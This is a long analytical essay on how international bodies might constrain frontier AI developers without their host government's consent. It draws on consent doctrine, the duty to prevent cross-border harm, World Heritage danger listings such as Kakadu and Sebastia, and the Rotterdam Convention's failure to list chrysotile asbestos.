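# International mechanisms for constraining AI systems or developers over a host government's objection

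## When an outside body can act without a government's consent

International organisations often judge things inside a single country, such as a disease outbreak, a bank, a uranium plant or a coral reef. Usually the country's government has asked for the judgement or at least tolerates it, but sometimes the organisation goes ahead over the government's objection. Some of these decisions legally bind the objecting government, many amount to public criticism, and a few hurt the country mainly because other governments, banks or insurers act on them.

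Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same problem. Most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are based in the United States (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) or China (including DeepSeek and Alibaba). In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) counts only a handful of actors, in the United States, China and Europe, with the energy, computing power, data, talent and capital to build such models. The dangers that worry Stauffacher (loss of human control over the most advanced systems, and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm) would spread beyond those places. In 2024, a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none of the major international AI governance initiatives.

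A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so a host state, meaning the state where a developer, company, facility or site is located, can avoid an unwelcome treaty by not joining. Wider membership would not solve this by itself. If every government except the American and Chinese ones signed a strict AI treaty, most frontier development would continue under the same law as before. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, collects forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies and sorts them into seven models, one of which is a body that enforces standards or restrictions. Such a body would need either the host state's cooperation or a way to work without it.

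### Flagging, listing and restriction

Flagging is a public finding or warning by an international body that creates no legal duty by itself. The World Health Organization does this when it declares an international health emergency, and each government decides how to respond. Listing means formally entering a named site, substance, company or country on a register with set rules, such as the list of World Heritage sites in danger that UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, keeps. A restriction forbids or limits an activity, trade, finance or access. Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every member state to freeze terrorist assets.

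Warnings and restrictions overlap in practice. An entry on a register can trigger a restriction if the register's rules or a national law provide for one, and a warning with no legal force can still scare off lenders. But the difference matters when the host government objects, because a warning doesn't require the host's cooperation. An organisation in Geneva can publish an alarming finding about an AI model without help from officials in Washington or Beijing. Stopping a training run in Texas requires American courts and police, but Brazil can block the same company's sales in Brazil without American help.

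### General and specific consent

"Without consent" can mean without general consent or without specific consent. A state gives general consent when it joins a treaty, and the treaty may let its bodies later decide against that state. It gives specific consent when it agrees to a particular decision, such as a listing. Most decisions that lawyers call non-consensual lack specific consent but rest on general consent.

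In the field's standard definition, from *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (Helfer, 2007), lawmaking is nonconsensual when it binds a member of a treaty or organisation to a legal obligation which that member never ratified or otherwise accepted. The definition therefore covers only states that have already joined. Helfer's examples include the Security Council's binding resolutions and the directives of the European Union (EU), where states have handed lawmaking power to a smaller group or a central institution. Another is amendment by majority, as at the International Monetary Fund, where certain amendments bind every member, including dissenters, once three-fifths of the members with 85% of the votes approve. International courts can have a similar effect when they read a treaty more expansively than its members expected. Most large treaty systems also hold a regular conference of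 their parties (the states that have agreed to be bound), which *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance* likens to an international legislature.

Helfer thinks it is too quick to say that a state consents in advance to later obligations because it joined a treaty knowing that its obligations would change. Most treaties contain no warning that they will keep growing, and international law has no police force, so a government that dislikes a later decision can often refuse to comply. It is more likely to refuse the more control over its own affairs it would lose, whatever it signed years before. The jurist Christian Tomuschat, whom Helfer cites, called anticipatory consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction". The freedom to leave a treaty does little to support the argument for consent, because withdrawal is often very hard in practice and does not cancel obligations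 that a state already had.

The two positions seem to be about different questions. General consent is normally enough to make a decision lawful, but specific consent is a better guide to whether the host will carry it out.

Treaty drafters often restore some of the control that a state gives up through general consent. Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no member formally objects, so the host can block it and its specific consent is in effect required again. An opt-out lets a state avoid being bound by a new decision by rejecting it, while the decision still binds the other members. A state that never joined the treaty (a non-party) has not given even general consent, so a different default rule applies to it.

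### What sovereignty protects

Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members. No state is legally subordinate to another, and a majority of states has no general authority over the rest. Article 2(7) says the Charter gives the UN no authority to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except for enforcement under Chapter VII. That chapter lets the Security Council impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them.

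How much Article 2(7) protects depends on what counts as domestic. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that the answer changes as international relations develop. Once a state has taken on an international duty about a subject, it can no longer claim that the subject is purely domestic. UN organs have also read the word "intervene" narrowly. South Africa invoked Article 2(7) for years against debates on apartheid, but the General Assembly kept debating and condemning apartheid. A UN finding that an AI system is dangerous would therefore probably survive an Article 2(7) objection, but a UN order about how a company must train its models would be much harder to defend outside Chapter VII.

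A state's basic protection against treaties it has not joined is Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party without its consent. The rule does not stop the parties from changing their own conduct towards outsiders. Suppose fifty states, not including the United States, agree to buy AI services only from developers that have passed an international inspection. Their treaty would close fifty markets to American companies that refuse inspection, without placing any duty on the United States. Lawyers call this a market-access measure, a condition that states place on foreign goods, services or companies entering their own market. Its main legal limits are any trade commitments the fifty states have already made to the United States.

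Companies add a further difficulty because international law places most of its duties on states. A treaty normally cannot impose a fine on a developer or require it to delete a model. A government has to pass a statute, assign a regulator, and enforce the law. Even when the UN puts a company on a sanctions list, the company can still use its accounts until a bank freezes them under national law. The EU is the main exception because its members created a system whose regulations apply directly to companies.

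If the host government declines to legislate, outsiders have to reach the company through other states where it sells, rents data centres, buys chips or keeps its money. *International AI Institutions* treats this as a separate approach, unilateral regulation with effects abroad, and cites export controls on the AI chip supply chain as an example.

### The duty to prevent cross-border harm

A host state that joins no AI treaty still has duties under customary international law, the rules that arise from what states generally do and accept as law. The relevant duty is not to let its territory become a source of serious harm to others. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, gave the fullest recent account of this duty in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change.

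The Court traced the duty to the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada, in which the tribunal held in 1941 that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case between the United Kingdom and Albania, the Court held more broadly that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Later cases narrowed the language to the environment and set the standard as due diligence, under which a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant damage but does not guarantee that no harm will occur.

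In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice said that a state's duty to prevent significant harm requires legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism, and that the state must monitor whether they work. The duty begins when there is a risk of significant harm and becomes more demanding as the harm grows more likely or more serious. Richer and more capable states must do more. A state may not disregard plausible indications of potential risk just because the science is uncertain.

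The Court said a government may be responsible if it has not taken the measures needed to limit emissions by private companies under its jurisdiction. Some governments had argued that emissions by private actors are not acts of the state. The Court replied that this question does not arise, because the breach is the state's own failure to regulate.

If the Court's reasoning about emissions applied to AI training, the United States and China would owe the rest of the world a serious effort to regulate their frontier developers. But parts of this analogy are weak. The Court could draw on decades of scientific assessment of greenhouse gases, and it held that the duty is owed to all states because of their common interest in shared things such as the atmosphere and the high seas. The Corfu Channel wording is not about the environment and probably applies more readily to AI, but it requires that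 the host know of the acts and that they violate other states' rights. The opinion also leaves a reluctant host considerable room, since states need not conclude treaties, though they must make good-faith efforts towards some form of collective action. As the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* points out, advisory opinions are not binding, though a unanimous one from fifteen judges carries substantial weight.

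### When an injured state may hit back

If the analogy holds and a host is in breach, an injured state can demand that the host end the breach and make reparation for the damage. For reparation, the International Court of Justice requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. Responsibility itself doesn't require proof of damage, so in principle a state could complain that a host is recklessly failing to regulate before any disaster occurs.

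If complaint fails, the injured state may take countermeasures. These are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation towards the wrongdoer, and that the earlier wrong excuses. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility:

- The target must be a state that has actually committed a wrongful act.
- The aim must be to bring that state back into compliance. Punishment is not a permitted aim.
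- The injured state must first call on the other to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights.
- The response must be proportionate to the injury, reversible as far as possible, and free of any use of force or breach of fundamental human rights.

The injured state decides for itself whether it may take countermeasures, without a prior ruling from a third party. If it is wrong about the breach, its own countermeasure becomes a wrongful act. The Commission also left open whether uninjured states may take countermeasures on behalf of all states. This is a large gap for AI, because many of the feared harms would threaten all states about equally.

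Many measures need no special legal justification. Unless it has promised the host government otherwise, a state may refuse visas to a company's staff, end a research partnership or keep the company's products out. Lawyers call these unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion, and a cautious government will usually try them first.

### The argument over lawmaking without consent

The case for overriding objections comes mostly from economics. Guzman (2011), in *Against Consent*, imagines a state whose industry pollutes its neighbour. With invented numbers, stricter controls might cost the polluter 10 and bring it 4 in cleaner air, while the neighbour would gain 9. Together the two states would gain 3, but the polluter would lose 6, so it refuses. Economists would call the controls a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, in which the winners gain more than the losers lose. A consent requirement allows only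 Pareto improvements, in which nobody loses.

The neighbour could get round this by paying the polluter 7, which would leave both better off. Guzman accepts that such deals happen; on one reading, developing countries accepted strong patent and copyright rules in the 1990s in return for trade concessions. But bargains become harder as more states take part. Twenty-three states negotiated the original world trade agreement, while the World Trade Organization had 153 members when Guzman wrote, and its then-current round of talks was stuck. The polluter in this example also starts out legally free to pollute. On the International Court of Justice's account of customary law, it lacks that freedom once the harm is significant, so its neighbour should not have to pay full price.

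The argument is strongest for global public goods, which are benefits that nobody can be shut out of and that one country can use without leaving less for others. A stable climate is the usual example, and protection from an out-of-control AI system would be another. Every state gains whether or not it contributes, so each has a reason to leave the work to others, and a single holdout may be able to undo the whole effort. Guzman, who considers a world legislature utopian, proposes a modest response. International organisations would issue more recommendations and guidelines without unanimous approval, and governments would treat these with more respect. Most of this would count as flagging.

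One of several replies from defenders of consent is that states are more likely to ignore a rule imposed on them. Helfer describes a trade-off in which binding every state solves the problem of states that stay out but worsens the problem of states that don't comply. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on states' incentives. Some problems resemble what game theorists call a Stag Hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating so long as the others do. Helfer puts counter-terrorism in this group. In 2001 the Security Council took the core of a treaty on terrorist financing that only four states had ratified and made it binding on all 191 UN members, most of which had their own reasons to comply. Protecting the global environment looks more like a Prisoners' Dilemma, in which each state gains by defecting whatever the others do, so an imposed rule needs outside pressure or linked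 benefits to work.

AI development may or may not be a Prisoners' Dilemma, depending on what governments believe about it. A government has reason to hold back if its rivals do when it thinks an uncontrolled system would endanger its own people as much as anyone else's. If it instead thinks the benefits will go to whoever develops the technology first, it has reason to press ahead whatever its rivals do, and a vote by an international body will not change that.

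A rule made over a state's objection also raises a question of legitimacy, because it can look like plain coercion and the people subject to it may have had no say. Guzman answers that almost no other political system demands unanimity, and that most people would consider a national parliament undemocratic if it did. That is fair, but most international bodies, unlike parliaments, are not elected, and Guzman concedes that reversing their mistakes will normally require the consent of every member.

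The objection about great powers seems to me-too easily to get lost in this debate, and it may matter most for AI.

 

In *The Decay of Consent*, Krisch (2014) examined antitrust, climate change and terrorist financing to see whether international law was moving away from consent. He found that the law kept much of its consensual character, but that governments increasingly worked around it by informal and unilateral means, often with a marked hierarchy among states. For example, American courts have since 1945 applied US competition law to conduct abroad that affects the US market, without needing a treaty. Krisch has some sympathy for the public goods argument but considers it one-sided.

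Benvenisti and Downs (2014), in *Comment on Nico Krisch, "The Decay of Consent"*, go further and doubt that formal consent ever protected weaker states much. They borrow the legal scholar Joseph Weiler's comparison of most states' consent to that of a computer user accepting an operating system upgrade.

Powerful states have found ways to act on weaker ones without their agreement. Guzman notes that the Security Council's binding measures have, with few exceptions, fallen on small, weak or unpopular countries. But the leading AI developers are based in the two most powerful states in the world, and a mechanism's success against a small country may be little evidence that it would work against either one.

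The alternative is to offer governments something in return for their consent. Stauffacher proposes a binding agreement that addresses only extreme risks and covers only systems above a very high threshold of computing power and capability, paired with promises of AI access for countries that lack it. The argument is that promising to avoid outcomes that would endanger every country does little harm to any country's development. The proposal might well attract states that host no frontier developer, but it offers less to the United States and China, which already have the technology and whose agreement matters most.

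### Four questions for each case

Existing international regimes have faced objecting governments many times, over reefs, pesticides, weapons, seabed mining and banks. Four questions show how those confrontations differ.

The decision to act may rest with a committee of governments, a panel of experts, a single official or a court. Who decides affects how fast the body can act and how easily a powerful host government can pressure it.

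A host government can block a decision outright if the body decides by consensus or the host holds a veto. If the host has a right to opt out, it can exempt itself, but the decision still applies to others. A host with none of these powers may still be able to cause delays by withholding information or refusing entry to inspectors.

An outside body's decision may legally bind no one, the host state, or only other states, which then act on the company from outside the host's territory.

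Host governments sometimes denounce an outside body's decision and then quietly do much of what the body wanted. Companies sometimes change course while their government is still protesting.

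## World Heritage sites listed as in danger against a government's wishes

Under Article 11(3) of the World Heritage Convention, a treaty that UNESCO's members adopted in 1972, a site can go on the World Heritage List only if the state where it lies agrees. A committee of governments can later add the site to the List of World Heritage in Danger without that state's consent.

Governments tend to want World Heritage status, which brings prestige and tourists, but dread having a site listed as in danger. A danger listing can bring money and technical help, but many governments see it as a public reprimand, as Völkerrechtsblog's *The Great Barrier Reef and the List of World Heritage in Danger* (2024) describes. UNESCO's staff insist that it is not a sanction. An independent study they commissioned on the list's image recommended using its off-putting name less.

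### How a site gets onto the danger list

The World Heritage Committee, made up of 21 states elected by the Convention's parties, decides whether to list a site as in danger. Three expert bodies advise it: the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) on natural sites, the International Council on Monuments and Sites (ICOMOS) on historic ones, and ICCROM, a conservation institute in Rome. They investigate and make recommendations, but only the Committee's member states vote.

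Most of the procedure is in UNESCO's *Operational Guidelines for the Implementation of the World Heritage Convention* (2023), which the Committee writes and can revise. It normally runs as follows:

1. A report of a threat reaches the secretariat. The Committee asks governments to give notice of major construction before they take decisions that would be hard to reverse, but scientists and campaign groups can also write in. The secretariat then checks their information with the host "as far as possible".
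2. The Committee may send a reactive monitoring mission, a visit by experts who cannot be nationals of the host state. The World Heritage Fund pays for it.
3. The Committee considers whether the danger is serious and specific. An "ascertained" danger is proven and imminent, while a "potential" one could be a planned development or a threat of war. In either case, human action must be able to correct it.
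4. The Committee votes. Listing needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, so if all 21 vote, 14 can list a site and eight can prevent it.
5. If the site goes on the list, the Committee proposes corrective measures to the host and reviews progress every year. A site that has lost the qualities it was listed for can be struck off the World Heritage List altogether, by another two-thirds vote and after consultation with the host.

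None of these steps forbids a mine or a tower block. When the Committee listed Yellowstone National Park in 1995, partly because of a planned gold and copper mine, it noted that the mining permit was "entirely a domestic decision" for the United States. The Convention gives its parties a general duty to protect their heritage, but the Committee cannot fine a government or halt a company's project.

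Article 11(4) creates the danger list for sites that need major conservation work and "for which assistance has been requested", which sounds like a request from the host. But it also lets the Committee make a new entry "at any time, in case of urgent need". The guidelines address this by letting any Committee member or the secretariat request the assistance, and by allowing the assistance to be only a message of concern. On this reading, the listing can itself be the assistance, even if the host hasn't asked for any.

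A site can also be added to the main list through an emergency process. An ordinary nomination takes nearly four years under the 2023 guidelines, including a preliminary expert assessment, a compulsory gap of at least twelve months and almost a year and a half of evaluation. In an emergency, a state submits a dossier on the site and the danger, the secretariat passes it to the advisers immediately, and the Committee can put the site on both the main list and the danger list at one session. This is an urgent-action power, which allows the normal timetable to be skipped because harm is imminent. Consent is still needed, since the dossier has to come from a state party.

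### Kakadu and the Jabiluka mine

The hardest test of the Committee's power over an unwilling host came in 1998 and 1999, over the Jabiluka uranium mine in Australia's Northern Territory. Kakadu National Park, which surrounds the mine, is on the World Heritage List for both its natural and cultural value. When Australia nominated the park, it left out the land around the Jabiluka deposit and two existing mines, so Jabiluka was legally outside the protected area. Affolder, in *Democratising or Demonising the World Heritage Convention?*, calls the excluded areas three "holes" in the site. Energy Resources of Australia (ERA) was developing the mine, and the Mirrar, the Aboriginal traditional owners, opposed it.

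Scientists and conservation groups alerted the Committee in 1997 and 1998. In June 1998, the month construction began, the Committee decided to send a mission. The Committee's chairman, Francesco Francioni, led the team, which visited from 26 October to 1 November. The experts found that the mine endangered the landscape and the Mirrar's cultural ties to it, and concluded that the project should not go ahead.

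The Committee met in Kyoto a month later and accepted the report as thorough and credible, but it did not list the park at once. The World Heritage Committee's *Decision on Kakadu National Park* (1998) gave Australia until 15 April 1999 to explain how it would reduce the threats. Because the two sides disagreed about the science, including the water modelling and the long-term storage of radioactive waste, the Committee also asked the Australian government's scientists to carry out a full review and UNESCO to have an independent panel check it. The Committee would decide at an extraordinary session in July 1999 whether to list Kakadu immediately. Australia told the Committee that construction would continue, but that it would allow no uranium mining, no work on the mill and no exports from the mine for six months.

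In its formal reply in April, Australia opposed a danger listing and maintained that the Jabiluka mine would not harm the park's World Heritage values. IUCN and ICOMOS reviewed the reply and were not persuaded. *World Heritage reports oppose Jabiluka mine* (Green, 1999) reports that in May both called for a danger listing unless the mine was stopped. ICCROM also supported a listing.

Australia also argued that the Committee could not legally put a site on the danger list without the host's consent. The United States and Nepal have taken the same position. Affolder's account of the drafting gives it some support. A 1969 meeting of experts said that danger listing must not lead to interference in a state's domestic affairs, and a 1972 drafting report said that both lists would require the host's consent.

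The opposing argument starts from the treaty's final wording, which expressly requires consent for the main list but not for the danger list. IUCN's legal analysis distinguished ordinary cases, which presuppose a request for assistance, from cases of urgent need, in which the Committee may act on its own. The Committee had also set a precedent in 1991, during the war in Croatia, when it listed the old city of Dubrovnik without waiting for a request. IUCN's reading seems better, although the drafters probably did not intend it.

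Australia did not need to win this argument in 1999, because the Committee, meeting in Paris on 12 July, decided against listing Kakadu. Australia was one of the Committee's 21 members, and Green (1999), in *World Heritage Committee caves in on Kakadu*, reported that only Cuba argued for listing.

Lobbying is one likely reason. Jacqui Katona, who represented the Mirrar, said before the vote that Australia was using its contributions to UNESCO, the uranium trade and elections to UN posts to win support. John Mulvaney, an Australian professor, suggested that the American delegation had changed sides to placate Australia after the United States imposed tariffs on Australian lamb. These allegations come from opponents, were reported in a newspaper that campaigned against the mine, and are hard to verify. Affolder, in a law review, also describes "extensive lobbying" of the Committee.

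Australia had also made concessions that gave the other governments a respectable reason to wait. The government and ERA agreed to limit mining at Jabiluka while the nearby Ranger mine was operating, which could have delayed full production until about 2009. The government also promised further work on protecting a sacred site and more public services for the Mirrar and other Aboriginal communities. The delay did ERA little harm, at least in the short run. Its chief executive said the company could still meet its commercial obligations, and it had not planned to mine Jabiluka the following year anyway.

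The legal argument failed in 2003, when the Committee, at an extraordinary session, rejected an Australian amendment to the guidelines that would have given each host a veto over danger listings. By then campaigners had turned from UNESCO to the company's shareholders, and the mine was in trouble. By 2004 ERA had promised not to mine at Jabiluka without the Mirrar's agreement. The Committee may have helped indirectly. The Mirrar's organisation said in 1999 that better public services would make its people less dependent on mining royalties, and so better able to refuse.

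### The Great Barrier Reef, Dresden and Liverpool

Australia has faced a similar threat over the Great Barrier Reef, which has been on the World Heritage List since 1981. A UNESCO and IUCN mission in 2012 raised the prospect of a danger listing, and environmental groups used it to press the government for years. Within about six years, Australia had committed an extra US$370 million to reducing pollution and breeding hardier corals. Under pressure from campaigners, several European banks withdrew their support for developments that might harm the reef. The threat seems to have made it politically harder for the government to do little, though it was not the only reason for action, since Australia had its own reasons to protect a major tourist attraction.

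The Great Barrier Reef has stayed off the danger list. In 2023 the Committee postponed the decision for a year. UNESCO's staff and IUCN then advised against a listing in 2024, even though they found that the reef "remains under serious threat" after severe coral bleaching. They praised Australia's progress, asked for tougher targets on water quality and emissions, and suggested that the Committee could reconsider a listing in 2026. Völkerrechtsblog points out that a decision against listing doesn't mean the site is safe. In July 2026 the Committee added six sites to the danger list, but not the reef.

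The Elbe valley around Dresden, Germany, joined the World Heritage List in 2004. The city wanted to build a road bridge across the valley, and voters backed it in a 2005 referendum. In 2006 the Committee put the valley on the danger list and threatened to remove it from the main list. The authorities went ahead with the bridge, and some residents protested against UNESCO's involvement. The Committee removed the valley from the main list in 2009, and the bridge opened in 2013.

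The World Heritage Committee put Liverpool's historic docks on the danger list in 2012, against British opposition, because of a plan for large new buildings along the waterfront. Development continued, and the Committee removed the site from the World Heritage List in 2021.

Some sites listed as in danger over building plans avoid deletion. Cologne Cathedral came off the danger list after two years, once the city had given up plans for towers across the river. ArtDependence's *UNESCO World Heritage* reported that the Committee took Vienna's historic centre off the danger list in 2026, nine years after adding it over a high-rise project. The outcome depends largely on how much the authorities value the World Heritage label compared with the project. Deletion is the Committee's heaviest penalty, and after using it the Committee has no further penalty to threaten.

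### What 91 danger listings show

Famous disputes can mislead because they tend to be those in which a rich government fought back. Hølleland, Hamman and Phelps, whose work Völkerrechtsblog discusses, examined 91 danger listings made between 1978 and 2017, reading the Committee's decisions and background reports on each. They recorded who had asked for each listing and the specific reason for it, such as an earthquake or a new dam. They then grouped the reasons into broader categories, such as war and civil unrest, natural disasters and development projects.

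Host states requested about a quarter of the listings. UNESCO's expert advisers, often together with its staff, requested another quarter, monitoring missions about a fifth, and the Committee slightly more than a fifth. In the remaining cases, UNESCO's director-general made the request or the records did not show who had. Outsiders therefore often start the listing process, but a host government that made no request did not necessarily object, since it may have been content to let others ask.

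War and unrest were the most common reason for listing, at around 40%, and the one for which governments were most likely to ask for help. Governments were much less willing to draw attention to development projects that they had approved or wanted. These projects made up only 8% of the listings that states requested, compared with 44% of those that UNESCO's staff, advisers and missions requested. A frontier AI project would be far more like a development project than a war. Its host government would probably be proud of it, and someone else would have to raise the complaint.

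The researchers also found that 89% of the listings happened while the host was not a member of the Committee, which they took as a sign that members can shield their own sites. Kakadu fits that explanation, but the figure alone is weaker evidence than it seems. The Committee's 21 seats equaled only about 11% of the Convention's parties by 2017, so choosing countries at random would have produced nearly the same result. A larger share of parties held seats in earlier decades, when the Convention had fewer parties, and members tend to have more sites than other states, so there may still be some shielding.

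The study covers only sites that were listed as in danger and still had World Heritage status. It therefore leaves out Kakadu and the Great Barrier Reef, where the threat of listing may have been enough to change the host government's behaviour, and Dresden, which lost its status after listing failed to stop the construction of a bridge.

### When another power controls the site

The six additions of July 2026, made at the Committee's session in Busan, South Korea, were not a series of decisions against objecting hosts. UN News' *Conflict and crisis put six World Heritage sites at risk* (2026) lists sites in Lebanon, South Sudan, Suriname and Ukraine, along with Sebastia in the occupied West Bank. Palestine, which the Committee recognises as the state party for Sebastia, had asked for that listing, though Israel objected loudly to it.

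Sebastia is an ancient hilltop city with a Palestinian village beside it. The Oslo Accords of the 1990s put the village under Palestinian civil administration and Israeli security control, and the ancient acropolis under full Israeli control. In November 2025 Israel announced plans to expropriate about 1,800 dunams (445 acres) for what it called the development of the site. Palestine nominated Sebastia under the emergency procedure, ICOMOS supported the nomination, and on 24 July the Committee added the site to both the World Heritage List and the List of World Heritage in Danger.

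Israel National News quoted an official at Israel's foreign ministry as saying that Palestinian membership of UNESCO "has no legal effect under international law" and that Israel does not recognise Palestinian nominations. On this view, the Committee acted without valid consent. The Committee's vote implies that it believed the rightful host had consented, even though a different government that controls much of the land had not.

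The listing has had little visible effect so far. Emek Shaveh, an Israeli heritage group that opposes the expropriation, says in its statement *Sebastia inscribed as a World Heritage Site in Palestine* (2026) that Israel's own High Court had frozen the expropriation with an injunction while it waited for the government's position. According to La Opinión's *Acusan a Israel de usar la arqueología como arma para expropiar tierras* (2026), Israel set aside about US$39 million shortly after the Busan session to expand its control of archaeological sites in the West Bank.

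An earlier Palestinian listing had more effect. In 2014 the Committee listed the terraced farmland of Battir, south of Jerusalem, and Emek Shaveh believes the listing helped stop Israel from building a section of its separation barrier there. The protection has since weakened, and Israel has authorised a new settlement in the core of the site.

Ukraine was in a similar position over Tauric Chersonese, the ruins of an ancient Greek city in Crimea, which Russia has occupied since 2014. Ukraine began preparing the case for a danger listing in 2024, and the Committee agreed on 23 July 2026. By then Russia had built a "historical and archaeological park" at the site. Coynash (2026), in *Chersonese in Russian-occupied Crimea added to UNESCO List of World Heritage in Danger*, welcomes the decision but acknowledges that UNESCO has no effective way to make Russia comply.

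*UNESCO adds ancient Crimea ruins to heritage danger list* (AFP, 2026) reports that UNESCO has had no access to Chersonese since Russia seized Crimea. UNESCO staff and the UN's satellite centre still documented new construction and excavations there. A government that keeps inspectors out can therefore hide less than it used to, at least when the danger comes from construction or digging. Satellites could also detect a new data centre, but they could not show what a model inside it could do.

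Israel and Russia still have duties towards these sites as parties to the Convention. Article 6(3) forbids a party to take deliberate measures that might damage heritage on another party's territory. ICOMOS Lebanon (2026) invoked this rule against Israel after the Busan session listed Beaufort Castle, a medieval fortress in southern Lebanon that Israeli forces captured in May. It said the Israeli military detonated roughly 700 tonnes of explosives beneath the castle's ridge about a week after the listing. The group called for an independent inspection because nobody had yet measured the damage.

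In the Kakadu dispute, the government that objected to the listing could also stop the mine. At Sebastia and Chersonese, the legal host agreed to the listing but could not stop the digging. The Busan decisions are therefore good evidence that the Committee will anger a powerful government, but not that it will overrule a host. A dispute over an AI developer in Texas or Hangzhou would resemble Kakadu, because the United States and China each have both legal title to their territory and control of it.

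### Could the danger list reach a data centre?

The danger list could affect an AI developer only indirectly, because it covers places already on the World Heritage List, not companies, chips or models. The Committee could list a site as in danger if a data centre physically threatened it, for example by draining its wetlands or running power lines across a protected landscape. The data centre would not have to be inside the site; for natural sites, the guidelines include development projects "so situated that the impacts threaten the property".

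Mines just outside national parks are the closest precedents, and the North American ones were less confrontational than Kakadu. The mine near Yellowstone would have been three miles outside the park. The National Park Service and a senior Interior Department official asked for the UNESCO mission, and the Clinton administration later arranged a land swap to acquire the company's interests. Critics still denounced the affair as a UN takeover. Members of Congress repeatedly introduced a bill to give Congress control over such designations, but it had not passed when Affolder wrote in 2007.

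In 1998, the Committee's director asked Canada's national government to talk to Alberta about reconsidering its approval of the Cheviot mine, a few kilometres from Jasper National Park. Alberta's environment minister resented people from elsewhere telling Albertans how to run their province. The Committee never put the park on the danger list, and by 2006 it was asking Canada only to minimise harm from the mine's operation.

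If a frontier developer built a large data centre on the edge of Yellowstone with the American government's support, IUCN could report the threat, and 14 governments could put the park back on the danger list over the American government's objection. They would probably ask the company to use less water or to build elsewhere. The company could comply and still train the same model in another state.

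A similar list for AI would depend on governments choosing to take part. The Committee has power over Kakadu only because Australia nominated the park, which it did because World Heritage status is worth having. An AI register would need to offer something that the American and Chinese governments wanted, such as easier access to foreign markets for approved laboratories. Otherwise they could avoid the danger list by never nominating anything.

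### American withdrawal from UNESCO

Leaving UNESCO does not release the United States from the Convention, which is a separate treaty with its own exit clause. Under Article 35, a party that wants to leave must give written notice and wait twelve months. The first Trump administration announced a withdrawal from UNESCO in 2017, the Biden administration rejoined in 2023, and the second Trump administration announced another withdrawal in July 2025, which takes effect at the end of December 2026.

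Once the withdrawal takes effect, the United States will lose its vote in UNESCO's governing bodies and will no longer owe membership dues. Unless it also leaves the Convention, it will keep its vote in the assembly of parties that elects the Committee and its duties towards its own World Heritage sites and those of other parties, and the Committee will still be able to list an American site as in danger.

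A government that leaves UNESCO can still have its sites put on the danger list unless it also leaves the World Heritage Convention. The United States was outside UNESCO from the end of 1984 until 2003. In that time the Committee put Yellowstone on the list, and an American delegation sat on the Committee that decided the Kakadu case. Israel left UNESCO in 2019, and ICOMOS Lebanon still regards it as fully bound by the Convention. As of Affolder's 2007 review of the disputes, governments had objected strenuously to the Committee's decisions but had not withdrawn from the Convention.

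## Hazardous chemicals: consensus, majority votes and trade bans

Chemicals treaties list products that companies make and sell abroad, so the host state's industry can lose customers when a product is listed. They are therefore a closer model for AI than the World Heritage system, which lists places. Three of these treaties give an objecting government different powers. Under the Rotterdam Convention of 1998, one government can block a listing. Under the Stockholm Convention of 2001, the other parties can outvote the objector, which can then exempt itself. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the parties can tighten existing limits by a vote that binds the losing side, and they ban trade in the listed substances with countries that have not joined.

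### White asbestos and the Rotterdam veto

The Rotterdam Convention (Secretariat of the Rotterdam Convention, 2020) gives each party nine months after receiving guidance on a newly listed chemical to say whether it will accept imports, refuse them or accept them on conditions. Listing does not itself ban the chemical. Exporting governments must make sure that their companies respect each party's decision. A government that refuses imports must also stop production for its own market, so it can't use the listing to protect a local producer.

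The producer's government has little control over the early stages of listing a chemical. Once governments in two different regions report banning or severely restricting the chemical, the Chemical Review Committee, a group of government-appointed experts, checks their reports against the treaty's criteria. The committee can decide by a two-thirds vote to recommend a listing. But the conference of all the parties makes the final decision, and it has to reach consensus.

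Chrysotile, or white asbestos, has been stuck at that last stage for two decades. It causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, and builders in many developing countries still use it in cement roofing and pipes. In 2002 an interim committee recommended listing all forms of asbestos, as the research institute IISD recorded. Governments listed five other types in 2004, but Canada, China, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and India were among those that kept chrysotile off the list, according to Hazards (2006), a British workplace-safety magazine.

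The permanent expert committee again recommended listing chrysotile in February 2005. In 2006 the conference agreed that it met the criteria but could not agree to list it. The Rotterdam Convention's official history, *Chrysotile asbestos*, records the same result at every conference up to 2023, and the 2025 conference was the tenth in a row to end without a listing.

The objectors have changed over the years. Insurance Journal (2011) lists those for 2011, and Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances* lists those for 2017. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 9 May 2023* and *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025) cover the last two conferences.

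| Conference | Governments reported as objecting |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Canada, India, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Russia, Ukraine |
| 2011 | Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Vietnam |
| 2017 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Syria, Zimbabwe |
| 2023 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Zimbabwe |
| 2025 | Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Russia |

Canada dropped its opposition in 2012, after its last asbestos mines had closed, and by 2023 Canada, Ukraine, Iran and Peru were speaking in favour of listing. Listing was still blocked, because a single objection is enough to prevent it. Belarus objected in 2025, just after joining the treaty.

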